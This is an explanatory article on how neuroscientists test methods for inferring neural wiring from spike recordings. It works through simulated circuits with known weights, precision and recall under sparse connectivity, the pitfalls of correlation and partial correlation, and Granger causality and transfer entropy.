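# Inferring connectivity from activity in simulated circuits with known wiring

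## What does it mean to infer wiring from activity, and how is it tested?

Connectivity inference means trying to work out which neurons in a circuit connect to which others from recordings of their activity. Neuroscientists have done this for more than half a century, first with pairs of cells and now with hundreds or thousands at once. The results are hard to check because the true wiring of almost every living circuit is unknown. Researchers therefore test their methods on simulated networks. They set every connection themselves, run the simulation, and compare the connections a method infers with the ones they set.

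### Neurons, spikes and weights

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Input from other neurons raises or lowers the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along a fibre (the axon) to other cells. The spikes of one neuron all look much alike, so it is enough to record their times, a list called the neuron's spike train.

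An axon meets other neurons at synapses. A spike arriving at an excitatory synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage and makes it more likely to fire, while a spike at an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely to fire. Either effect is usually small, so it typically takes many inputs adding up to make a neuron fire.

In a simulation with N neurons, all of this wiring fits into one N-by-N table, the weight matrix W. The entry W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i: positive if the synapse excites, negative if it inhibits, zero if there is no connection. Direction matters. If W_21 is 0.5 and W_12 is 0, neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and gets nothing back. In a simple model the input to neuron i at time t is

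input_i(t) = Σ_j W_ij s_j(t) + external_i(t)

where s_j(t) is the recent spiking of neuron j, smoothed over a few milliseconds, and the last term stands for everything that arrives from outside the network. The model neuron turns this input into spikes, and those spikes become input to other neurons a moment later.

A network is recurrent if its connections form loops, so that a signal leaving a neuron can return to it (for example, from neuron 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1). Most brain circuits are recurrent. In these networks, a neuron's activity can depend on its own past and on the activity of nearly all the other neurons, so an estimator has to distinguish direct connections from indirect influences.

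### Why not just look at the synapses?

Anatomists can map a brain's wiring directly. They fix a piece of brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. The largest such map of a mammalian brain at its release in 2025 covers one cubic millimetre of mouse brain and contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). It took nine years to make, according to Princeton Engineering's *For the first time, scientists map the half-billion connections*. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. Software does most of the tracing but makes mistakes, and Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that correcting them by hand for a whole mouse brain might take around 100,000 person-years.

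The other direct method is to attach a fine glass pipette to each of two cells (a patch clamp), make one spike and measure the voltage of the other. This shows whether a synapse exists, as well as its strength and direction, but researchers have patched only up to twelve cells at once, according to *Ensemble learning and ground-truth validation of synaptic connectivity inferred from spike trains* (Donner, Bartram and colleagues, 2024).

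Activity is much easier to measure than wiring. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that electrodes have recorded several thousand neurons at once, and that calcium imaging, a microscope method in which active cells light up, has recorded about a million in mouse cortex. The animal also survives, so the experimenter can record from it again under other conditions.

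This argument from cost has weakened somewhat since Das and Fiete (2019), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, called direct measurement "slow, expensive, or often infeasible". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They expect maps of ever-larger brains to become feasible while recordings still miss most of the cells, nearly the reverse of the situation that made inference attractive. But a traced map comes from dead tissue, and no one has solved the problem of deducing the circuit's behavior from it, so even a full map would leave open what the connections do in a working brain.

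### Three meanings of "connected"

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. Neuron j is structurally connected to neuron i if j makes a synapse onto i. The mouse map contains half a billion of these synapses. In a simulation, the non-zero entries of W are the structural connectivity.

Functional connectivity is any statistical dependence between the activities of two neurons, whatever causes it. Two cells in the visual system that both fire whenever a lamp flashes will have strongly correlated spike trains even if no synapse joins them, because the lamp drives both (common input). Functional connections are therefore not, in general, a subset of structural ones, although *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies* describes them that way.

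Neuron j has a directed causal influence on neuron i if intervening to make j spike would change what i does, which is what the patch-clamp experiment tests. The literature mostly calls this influence effective connectivity, which *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* defines as the influence that one neural system exerts over another.

Causal influence also differs from structure. The same synapse can have a large effect when the receiving cell is just below its firing threshold and almost none when the cell is far from firing. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) define the effective connection as the synaptic weight, combined with the time course of the synapse and multiplied by the receiving cell's gain, which is how strongly its firing responds to a small extra input. Because the gain depends on the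 state of the network, the effective connection between two neurons can change from one hour to the next while W stays fixed.

The field uses terms for connectivity loosely enough to cause trouble. For example, *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) calls the output of an estimator "effective connectivity", although the estimator had only passively recorded spikes to work with. "Inferred coupling" is a safer name, because the output is a score computed from statistics, and only a test can show whether it matches any synapse or causal influence.

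### A test, step by step

Barjuan and colleagues ran the whole procedure on one family of networks, so their study serves well as a worked case.

They began by choosing W. They placed 512 neurons in 64 small square compartments joined by narrow channels, to imitate cell cultures grown on patterned surfaces. Simulated axons grew along partly random paths and followed any walls they ran into. When an axon reached another neuron's input region, the program connected the two neurons with some probability. Four-fifths of the neurons were excitatory. About 1% of all ordered pairs of neurons were connected with the shortest axons, and about 4% with the longest.

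Each simulated network then ran for 200 seconds at each of eight levels of background noise and nine strengths of excitation. The same wiring could produce scattered, nearly random firing at one setting and bursts across the whole network at another.

The next choice is which neurons to record. Barjuan and colleagues kept the spikes of all 512 neurons, which experimenters cannot do. Charitat, Geffray and Pouzat (2026), in *Simulation Based Inference of a Simple Neural Network Structure*, point out that even large recordings capture only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the network. Some tests also use only part of the simulated network. Endo, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *A convolutional neural network for estimating synaptic connectivity from spike trains*, simulated 1,000 neurons and gave their estimator the spike trains of 50, and Wakhloo and Mizera recorded 200 out of 1,000 for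 5.6 hours of simulated time.

The estimator receives only the spike trains. Barjuan and colleagues used Generalized Transfer Entropy, which scores each ordered pair of neurons by how much the past activity of one helps to predict the activity of the other. For 512 neurons, this gives 261,632 scores, nearly all of them nonzero, so researchers have to choose a threshold to turn the scores into a wiring diagram. Barjuan and colleagues tried thresholds of one, two and three standard deviations above the average score.

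The choice of threshold can decide the result. In *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity*, Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013) recorded three types of neuron that drive a rhythm in the crab's stomach, one of the rare living circuits with known wiring. Five of the six possible directed connections exist. Their model gave a non-zero coupling for all six, and in all four animals the weakest coupling was for the connection that does not exist. A threshold in the right place therefore gives the correct diagram, but choosing it required knowing roughly how many connections to expect.

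The last step is to compare the inferred diagram with W, pair by pair.

### Scoring the answer

Each ordered pair falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a real connection that the estimator reports, and a false negative (FN) is a real one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a reported connection that does not exist, and a true negative (TN) is an unconnected pair that the estimator leaves alone. Most of the usual scores are ratios of these counts:

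- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real connections that the estimator finds.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unconnected pairs that it wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported connections that are real.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unconnected one, so 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

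The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, puts all four counts into one number for a given threshold:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 (every pair wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to +1 (every pair right).

These scores only measure whether an estimator finds the right connections, so weight error is used to measure how accurately it infers their strengths. One version is the sum of squared differences between the inferred couplings and the true entries of W, divided by the sum of the squared true entries. Wakhloo and Mizera instead report the correlation between true and reconstructed strengths. This is less strict, because an estimator that halves every connection strength gets a perfect correlation but a large error. For many estimators, correlation is the only sensible choice, since they return bits of information or log-probabilities,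 which don't share a unit with the true strengths.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose an estimator finds 90% of real connections and wrongly flags only 5% of unconnected pairs. In a network of 1,000 neurons, it would have to classify 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs.

| | 10% of pairs connected | 1% of pairs connected |
|---|---|---|
| Connected pairs | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Connections found (90%) | 89,910 | 8,991 |
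| Unconnected pairs | 899,100 | 989,010 |
| Wrongly flagged (5%) | 44,955 | about 49,450 |
| **Precision** | **about 67%** | **about 15%** |
| MCC | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The estimator distinguishes connected from unconnected pairs equally well in both columns, and its point on the ROC curve is the same. But in the sparser network, roughly 85% of the connections it reports are false, because unconnected pairs far outnumber connected ones. To reach even 50% precision there, with recall still at 90%, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Plain accuracy, the share of all pairs classified correctly, is misleading because it is about 95% in both columns, while an estimator that reported no connections at all would score 99% in the sparser network.

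Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn about this for classifiers in general and recommend plotting precision against recall. On that plot, random guessing scores the share of pairs that are connected, which is 0.01 in the sparse case, so a precision of 0.15 is clearly low but above chance. Donner and colleagues use the area under this curve as their main score for the same reason. The numbers in the table are also plausible. With the loosest threshold and the shortest axons, Barjuan and colleagues got a recall of at most 0.90 and a precision of at most 0.16, though the two maxima may come from different runs.

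Published scores may not be directly comparable, because simulated networks differ in density and papers define their terms differently. *Ensemble stacking mitigates biases in inference of synaptic connectivity* uses connection probabilities between 0.2 and 0.35. At a density of 20%, the estimator in the table would reach a precision of about 82%. Endo and colleagues use "FPR" for the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported connections that are false. In the sparse network above, the false discovery rate is 85%, while the ordinary false positive rate is 5%.

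### What a pass or a failure proves

Simulations usually make an inference method look better than it would on real recordings, because the spike times are exact, the recording can be any length, and the wiring doesn't change. Real electrodes pick up several cells at once, and spike-sorting software can miss spikes that nearly coincide. In the monkey recordings of Endo and colleagues, this blind period lasted up to 1.75 milliseconds, which may hide the start of a synapse's effect. So if a method fails on clean, plentiful data, there is little reason to trust it on worse data from a similar circuit. This is why a result from Das and Fiete matters. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) summarizes their result that in strongly recurrent networks, the inferred connections are biased however much data there is, even when the recording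 includes every neuron.

A failure in simulation counts against a method only if the simulation resembles the circuit the method will be used on. Barjuan and colleagues got both good and bad reconstructions of the same wiring by changing only noise and excitation. A bad score in a network that bursts constantly is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on a circuit that never bursts.

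Passing a test on a simulated circuit is much weaker evidence than failing one, because the simulation may share the estimator's assumptions. Endo and colleagues compared two of their own methods on two kinds of simulated neuron, and each method did better on the kind used to develop it. They had trained CoNNECT, a neural network, on simulations of the first kind, and had selected the settings of GLMCC, a statistical model, with simulations of the second. These results therefore don't show which method to use on recordings from a monkey.

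Real recordings usually come without a known wiring map to check the inferred connections against. *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks* (2025) inferred a network from 1,462 mouse neurons, but could not check it without such a map and returned to synthetic data. Endo and colleagues made a partial check by splitting their monkey recordings in half and running the estimator on each half. Strong excitatory connections mostly appeared in both halves, while many others appeared in only one. Such agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but a systematic bias would also appear in both halves.

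## Why does a correlation not show a connection?

Correlation is the simplest estimator of connectivity. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Connected neurons are usually correlated, but so are many unconnected ones. A network simple enough to solve by hand shows where the correlations between unconnected neurons come from.

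### How wiring turns into covariance

Let x be the list of all N activities, each measured from its average, and suppose that

x = Wx + ξ

Here ξ is noise, a random input that each neuron receives independently of the others. Its covariance matrix S has the noise variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model does not include time, so every influence acts instantly and the data are independent snapshots. Marrelec and Benali (2009), in *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling*, analyse the same model with whole brain regions in place of neurons.

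Moving Wx to the left gives (I − W)x = ξ, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). So x = (I − W)⁻¹ξ, and the covariance matrix is

C = (I − W)⁻¹ S (I − W)⁻ᵀ

The superscript T means transposing, which swaps rows and columns, and −T means inverting and transposing. The inverse equals a series, I + W + W² + W³ + …, whose terms have a direct meaning. The entry of W² for neurons i and j is Σ_k W_ik W_kj, which adds up every two-step path from j through some neuron k to i. W³ does the same for three-step paths. With unit noise (S = I), multiplying out gives

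C = I + [W + Wᵀ] + [W² + (Wᵀ)² + WWᵀ] + …

The first bracket contains the direct connections, in either direction. In the second, W² and its transpose represent relays, where one neuron reaches the other through a third, and WWᵀ represents common input. The entries of WWᵀ are Σ_k W_ik W_jk, which sums over every neuron k that drives both i and j. Later brackets contain longer relays and common input from sources several steps upstream. A measured covariance is the sum of all these terms, so we cannot tell from the covariance alone how much of it came from direct connections.

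Pernice, Staude and colleagues (2011), in *How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks*, describe each term as a path with two branches that start at the same neuron, one leading to i and the other to j. The series has a finite sum only if all eigenvalues of W (the factors by which W stretches its characteristic patterns of activity) are smaller than 1 in size. If the largest is close to 1, contributions shrink slowly as paths get longer, which is the strongly recurrent case discussed in a later section.

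Real neurons send spikes, but the formula still applies to some models of spiking neurons. According to *Motif Statistics and Spike Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (2012), it is exact for Hawkes models, in which each spike raises or lowers the target's firing rate by a fixed amount. In these models, the firing rates replace the noise variances. Wakhloo and Mizera derive an equation of the same form for a wide range of nonlinear networks, with effective connections in place of W, as long as the network is large and its firing is steady and asynchronous.

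### Partial correlation

Inverting C gets rid of the infinite series:

C⁻¹ = (I − W)ᵀ S⁻¹ (I − W)

For two different neurons i and j, with S_i for the noise variance of neuron i, the entry is

(C⁻¹)_ij = −W_ij/S_i − W_ji/S_j + Σ_k W_ki W_kj/S_k

where k runs over all the other neurons. The first two terms are the direct connections. Relays and common input have dropped out completely. What remains is a sum over common targets, neurons k that receive input from both i and j. Rescaling this entry gives the partial correlation:

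partial correlation of i and j = −(C⁻¹)_ij / √[(C⁻¹)_ii (C⁻¹)_jj]

The partial correlation between two neurons is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each neuron's activity the part that can be linearly predicted from all the other recorded neurons. If neuron 3 accounts for everything that neurons 1 and 2 have in common, their partial correlation is zero, and the estimator returns no direct connection between them.

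### Two networks of three neurons

Suppose neuron 3 drives neurons 1 and 2 with weights of 0.5, and all noise variances are 1. Then x_1 = 0.5x_3 + ξ_1 and x_2 = 0.5x_3 + ξ_2. Each has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their correlation is therefore 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though no synapse joins neurons 1 and 2. Their partial correlation is 0 because they also have no common target.

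Reversing both arrows makes neurons 1 and 2 drive neuron 3. Neurons 1 and 2 then receive only their own independent noise, so their correlation is 0. But because they share a target, (C⁻¹)_12 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their diagonal entries are both 1.25, so their partial correlation is −0.25/1.25 = −0.2.

The negative value comes from holding neuron 3 fixed. If neuron 3 is very active and neuron 1 is quiet, neuron 2 was probably active, since something had to drive neuron 3. Among snapshots with the same x_3, high values of x_1 therefore go with low values of x_2. This is Berkson's paradox, and *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* cites it as a reason why partial correlation can create a spurious link where plain correlation would not. Bayesian statistics calls this effect "explaining away", a term that does not mean accounting for a correlation by a common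 source.

| Wiring | Correlation of 1 and 2 | Partial correlation of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 drives 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 drive 3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 drives 1 and 2, which both drive 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If any non-zero value counts as a connection, correlation gives a false positive in the first network and partial correlation gives one in the second. Accepting a pair only if both values are non-zero avoids both errors. *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex* reports that Sanchez-Romero and Cole's combinedFC method, which combines the two measures with multiple regression, improved precision on simulated networks. The simple rule still fails in the third row of the table, where neurons 1 and 2 share a source and a target. Both measures are non-zero, but the two neurons are not connected. Their opposite signs are not a reliable way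 to detect this error, because making one of the two connections onto neuron 3 inhibitory turns the −0.2 into +0.2. In a densely wired circuit, most pairs of neurons probably share both a source and a target.

Real connections can also go undetected. In the first network, adding an inhibitory connection of −0.2 from neuron 1 to neuron 2 exactly cancels the effect of the common input and reduces the correlation between the two neurons to 0. In the second network, an excitatory connection of 0.25 from neuron 1 to neuron 2 cancels the common-target term and reduces the partial correlation to 0. Marrelec and Benali consider such exact cancellations unlikely, but a near-cancellation would be enough to hide a connection in noisy data.

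The inverse covariance does recover an imprecise version of the wiring. Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, use it to find the "moralized graph", in which every arrow becomes a plain line and an extra line joins any two units with a common target. They then search for the best-scoring set of arrows consistent with this graph. Their method covers only networks without loops, which excludes most brain circuits.

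Partial correlation also needs more data. The standard calculation requires more snapshots than neurons, since otherwise the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Partial correlations tend to be smaller than plain ones, so they are harder to distinguish from zero. This may partly explain why plain correlation has remained the standard in brain imaging, although *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* describes plain correlation's sensitivity to indirect connections as well known.

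### The direction of a connection

The covariance between two neurons is symmetric (C_12 = C_21), so it can't reveal the direction of a connection between them. A two-neuron example is enough to show that the variances don't reveal it either, which symmetry alone doesn't prove.

In one network, neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with a weight of 0.5, and each neuron's noise has variance 1. The variance of neuron 1 is then 1, the variance of neuron 2 is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5. In a second network, neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with a weight of 0.4, and the noise variances are 0.8 for neuron 1 and 1.25 for neuron 2. This gives the same three values: the variance of neuron 1 is 0.16 × 1.25 + 0.8 = 1, the variance of neuron 2 is 1.25, and the covariance is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), these values fully determine the distribution of the snapshots, so no statistic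 could tell the two networks apart, however much data it used.

The reversed network needed unequal noise variances, so assuming equal ones rules it out. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, prove that if all noise variances are equal, all units are recorded and the network has no loops, the covariances determine every arrow. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) relaxes the equal-variance condition. For two units, the receiver's noise variance divided by the sender's need only exceed 1 minus the squared weight, which is 0.75 for a weight of 0.5. This is the same as requiring that the receiver vary more than the sender. An experimenter would need some independent reason to believe this about two particular neurons, and it is hard to see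 where that would come from.

Loops make it even harder to infer the weights from correlations. A network of N neurons has N(N − 1) possible weights but only N(N + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances. With four neurons, that gives 12 unknowns and 10 equations, even if every noise variance is known. With 1,000 neurons, it gives 999,000 unknowns and 500,500 equations. Finding the weights then requires some other constraint, such as knowing that most of them are zero.

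Replacing the linear model with one made for spikes doesn't help if the data are still snapshots. Roudi (2010), in *Mean Field Theory for Non-equilibrium Network Reconstruction*, discusses the Ising model, which assigns a probability to each pattern of spiking and silent neurons in a short time bin. The model has one coupling per pair of neurons, so it treats connections as symmetric even when they aren't. In its simplest approximation, each coupling is the negative of the corresponding entry of C⁻¹. Roudi concluded that such models do not help to find the connections and turned to models that use time order, which the next section covers.

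### When a threshold on correlations is enough

In the first three-neuron network, the false link is weaker than the true ones. Neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.2, while each has a correlation of about 0.45 with neuron 3. A threshold at 0.3 would recover the right pairs. Lünsmann, Kirst and Timme (2017), in *Transition to reconstructibility in weakly coupled networks*, asked when some such threshold exists. They used a network that evolves in time:

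dx_i/dt = −x_i + α Σ_j A_ij (x_j − x_i) + noise

Each unit relaxes towards zero while its inputs pull it towards their own values. A_ij is positive if unit j connects to unit i and zero otherwise, and α scales the strength of every connection.

Lünsmann and colleagues use the path expansion in their argument. For small α, the covariance of a connected pair is proportional to α, because the direct connection contributes a path of one step. An unconnected pair has only paths of two or more steps, so its covariance is proportional to α². Halving α therefore halves the covariance of a connected pair and quarters that of an unconnected pair. They prove that every wiring diagram has a critical strength below which every connected pair is more correlated than every unconnected pair, so the right threshold recovers the network without error.

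The proof makes strong assumptions. The system is linear and stationary, all couplings are positive (so there is no inhibition), each unit receives independent noise of the same strength, and all units are recorded. The correlations come from solving an equation, so they contain no sampling error. "Recovers" means finding which pairs are connected, but not the direction of the connection. The proof shows only that a good threshold exists, and an experimenter who doesn't know the wiring still has to find it.

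There is no general formula for how the critical strength depends on size, because it depends on the wiring. However, it is easy to calculate for two unconnected units that share m sources. According to the equations of Lünsmann and colleagues, a single shared source causes no error at any strength. The critical α is about 1.16 with 2 shared sources, 0.17 with 10 and 0.016 with 100, so it falls roughly as 1/m. They also tested random networks of 16, 64 and 256 units with half of all possible links, and plotted the share of recoverable networks against α multiplied by N. The plot suggests that the critical strength falls roughly as 1/N in such networks, as expected, since the number of shared inputs grows in proportion to N. If each neuron kept the same number of inputs as the network grew, size should matter much less.

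Weak coupling removes the systematic error, but it also makes the correlations so small that random error can hide them. At the critical strength for 100 shared sources, the correlation between a source and its target is only about 0.007. It takes about 20,000 independent snapshots to reduce the standard error of a correlation to that size, and far more to sort thousands of pairs correctly.

Above the critical strength, whether a correlation threshold recovers the network depends on the details of the wiring. At α = 2, Lünsmann and colleagues recovered one 15-unit network perfectly, while no threshold worked for a statistically similar one. Rings in which every unit receives the same number of inputs from its neighbours can be recovered at any strength. Recovery suffers most when some units receive more inputs than others. A unit with many inputs is only weakly correlated with each of them,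 so a threshold low enough to detect its connections produces false ones elsewhere. Uneven numbers of outputs had almost no effect.

### The cross-correlogram and the jitter test

A correlation coefficient discards the timing of spikes, but the cross-correlogram, which Perkel, Gerstein and Moore proposed for this purpose in 1967, keeps it. *Inference of Monosynaptic Connections from Parallel Spike Trains* (Kobayashi and Shinomoto, 2024) describes it as a histogram of how long before or after each spike of neuron A each spike of neuron B occurred, usually with bins of about a millisecond.

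Suppose A fires 10,000 times and B fires independently at 5 spikes per second. Each 1-millisecond bin should hold about 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 of B's spikes, give or take 7. If the bin for 2 milliseconds after A's spikes holds 90, B fires then far more often than expected by chance. Neuroscientists take such a narrow peak as a sign of an excitatory synapse from A to B, and a dip as a sign of an inhibitory one. A peak or dip in the bins before A's spikes points to a synapse from B to A.

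The short delay matters because a direct connection is the fastest route. A signal takes time to reach and affect the receiving cell, and on a two-step path this happens twice. In Wakhloo and Mizera's simulations, direct connections produce fast peaks and two-step paths produce slower ones, but the measured correlogram is still the sum of all these peaks.

Published criteria differ in detail. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* accepts a putative excitatory connection if, among other conditions, the highest peak lies between 0.7 and 4.7 milliseconds and rises more than five standard deviations above a baseline. *Disrupted-in-schizophrenia-1 is required for normal pyramidal cell–interneuron communication and assembly dynamics* uses a window of 0.8 to 2.8 milliseconds and also requires the peak to exceed the one in the opposite direction. Its significance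 thresholds come from experiments that used light to establish which cells were connected.

Many correlograms also have a broad hump around zero, even for unconnected neurons. If a stimulus makes both cells fire, the hump reflects the stimulus. The shift predictor estimates it by pairing A's spikes from one trial with B's spikes from another, where the stimulus is the same but no synapse could have linked the spikes. This doesn't help with shared fluctuations that differ from trial to trial, such as changes in arousal, and the jitter test deals with those. *Closed Form Jitter Analysis of Neuronal Spike Trains* (2015) sets out one version:

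1. Cut A's spike train into short intervals, for example of 10 milliseconds, and count the spikes in each.
2. Move the spikes to random positions within their own interval, with no more than one in each 1-millisecond bin.
3. Compute the correlogram again, leaving B's spikes where they were.
4. Repeat this many times, and find how often the jittered count at a given delay reaches the real one.

Jittering preserves changes in firing rate slower than the interval but scrambles the timing within it. If only 1 in 1,000 jittered correlograms has as many spikes at 2 milliseconds as the real one, slow changes in rate are unlikely to explain the peak. For large recordings, *Circumstantial evidence and explanatory models for synapses in large-scale spike recordings* (2023) uses a faster approximation that compares the correlogram with a smoothed copy of itself. Large recordings also require many tests.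 With 100 neurons, even testing each ordered pair once at the 1-in-1,000 level would produce about ten false connections by chance.

The test treats any slow correlation as background and any fast one as a synapse. *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024) makes this separation of timescales explicit and argues that a direct connection is the most plausible explanation for a well-timed correlation of a few milliseconds. This is a reasonable default, but the jitter test only rules out slow causes. Suppose neuron 3 drives both A and B, and its spikes take effect after 1 millisecond in A and 3 milliseconds in B. B then tends to fire 2 milliseconds after A. The resulting peak is narrow and falls inside both published windows, and jittering destroys it just as it would destroy the effect of a real synapse.

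## What do Granger causality and other methods that use time order add?

If the recording includes a common driver, the driver's past activity can account for the false peak it produces in a cross-correlogram. Several estimators use this by predicting each neuron's activity from the earlier activity of all recorded neurons.

### Regression on the previous time step

Adding time steps to the linear network model gives

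x(t+1) = Wx(t) + ξ(t+1)

Multiply both sides by x(t)ᵀ and average over time. The left side becomes the lagged covariance matrix C(1), whose entry for neurons i and j is the average product of i's activity and j's activity one step earlier. On the right, the first term becomes WC(0), where C(0) is the ordinary covariance matrix. The noise term averages to zero, because new noise is unrelated to earlier activity. This leaves C(1) = WC(0), so

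W = C(1) C(0)⁻¹

A least-squares regression of each neuron's next value on the present values of all the neurons gives the same answer.

If neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with a weight of 0.5 and both have independent noise of variance 1, the lagged covariance is 0.5 from 1 to 2 and 0 from 2 to 1. This difference shows the direction of the connection, which snapshots could not do. The lagged covariance matrix C(1) also has N² entries, as many as W, so there are enough equations to solve for W. The derivation also holds with loops, common targets, and noise that several neurons share within a time step.

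The lagged covariance alone can still suggest connections that don't exist. Suppose neuron 3 drives neurons 1 and 2 with weights of 0.5 and keeps 80% of its own activity from one step to the next. Neurons 1 and 2 then have a lagged covariance of about 0.56 in both directions, although they aren't connected, because neuron 3 drives both and its activity is similar from one step to the next. Multiplying the lagged covariance matrix by C(0)⁻¹ gives the correct weight of 0 between them.

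The formula is exact only if the dynamics are linear, the recording includes every neuron, the time step matches the connection delay, and the noise is independent over time. Even then, a finite recording gives only an estimate of the two covariance matrices.

The time step is easy to get wrong. Suppose neuron 1 drives neuron 2, which drives neuron 3, both with weights of 0.5, and the experimenter samples only every second step. The activity then follows x(t+2) = W²x(t) + noise, so the estimator returns W², the matrix of two-step paths. This matrix shows a false connection of 0.25 from neuron 1 to neuron 3 and misses both real connections. Collecting more data at the same sampling rate would make the estimate of W² more precise but would not correct these errors.

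If the noise persists from one step to the next, it is correlated with earlier activity, and the estimator returns W plus an error. Unrecorded neurons usually cause a similar error, because their activity becomes part of the noise.

Real connections have a range of delays, so researchers usually include several earlier time steps as predictors, each with its own matrix of weights. This is a vector autoregressive model. With 100 neurons and 10 time steps, it has 100,000 coefficients, so it needs a lot of data.

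### Granger causality

Granger causality measures how much one neuron's past improves the prediction of another neuron's future. The economist Clive Granger developed it from an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, recount. To compute it from neuron j to neuron i, predict i's next value once without j's past and once with it, and compare the variances of the two prediction errors:

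F(j→i) = ln(error variance without j's past / error variance with j's past)

If j's past does not help predict i, the two variances are equal and F is 0. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* states that j Granger-causes i if at least one autoregressive coefficient from j to i is not zero. In a linear network, Granger causality therefore uses the same information as lagged regression to decide which connections exist.

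The size of F, however, depends on the receiver's noise as well as the synaptic weight. Suppose the sender is white noise (independent from step to step) with variance 1, the weight is 0.5, and the receiver's own noise has variance 1. Without the sender's past, the prediction error has variance 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Including the sender's past reduces this to 1, the variance of the receiver's noise, so F = ln(1.25/1) ≈ 0.22. If the receiver's noise has variance 4 instead, F = ln(4.25/4) ≈ 0.06, even though the synapse is the same. Lagged regression would estimate the weight as 0.5 in both cases.

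In this example, F = ln(1 + w²σ_s²/σ_r²), where w is the weight, σ_s² the sender's variance and σ_r² the variance of the receiver's noise. A weight of 1 onto the noisier neuron gives 0.22 again, so two synapses can have the same Granger causality when one is twice as strong as the other. The formula also squares the weight, so an inhibitory connection of −0.5 gives the same F as an excitatory one of 0.5. Larger coefficients generally go with larger values of F, as *Representing conditional Granger causality by vector auto regressive parameters* points out, but a connection's rank by F also depends on how noisy its receiver is and how active its sender is.

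The pairwise form of Granger causality uses only the pasts of the sender and the receiver. The conditional form also includes the pasts of the other recorded neurons, both when predicting with the sender's past and when predicting without it. Suppose neuron 3 drives neuron 1 after one step and neuron 2 after two steps, with weights of 0.5 and unit noise throughout. Neuron 1's past then helps predict neuron 2, reducing the error variance from 1.25 to 1.2, so the pairwise value from 1 to 2 is about 0.04. The value in the other direction is 0, which makes the false connection look like a real one-way connection. The conditional value is 0 in both directions, because neuron 3's past already contains any useful information that neuron 1's past could add. The conditional form can remove this kind of false connection only if the common driver is recorded. Gerhard and colleagues used it on their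 crab circuit, including the third neuron's activity in both models.

### Transfer entropy

Linear prediction can miss dependence between two signals. If a receiver responds to the square of a white-noise sender's activity, positive and negative inputs of equal size have the same effect. The linear correlation is then zero, and so is linear Granger causality, even though the sender's past is very informative about the receiver's activity.

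Transfer entropy covers such cases by replacing prediction error with uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the receiver's next value and the sender's past, given the receiver's own past:

T(j→i) = I(x_i(t+1) : past of x_j | past of x_i)

Transfer entropy measures how much the sender's past reduces uncertainty about what the receiver does next, given the receiver's own past. One can also condition on other neurons' pasts, as in conditional Granger causality.

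For Gaussian variables, transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so the reduction in entropy is half the logarithm of the ratio of error variances, and T = F/2. Transfer entropy therefore has the same defect as Granger causality when used to measure synaptic strength. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and unit noise, transfer entropy is about 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits.

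Dropping the linear model means the analysis needs more data. If it uses five past time bins per neuron, with a spike or no spike in each, two neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint histories, and the analyst needs the probability of a spike after each one. Adding a third neuron raises the number of histories to 32,768. The definition extends to any number of neurons, but direct estimates quickly become impractical.

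### The generalized linear model for spikes

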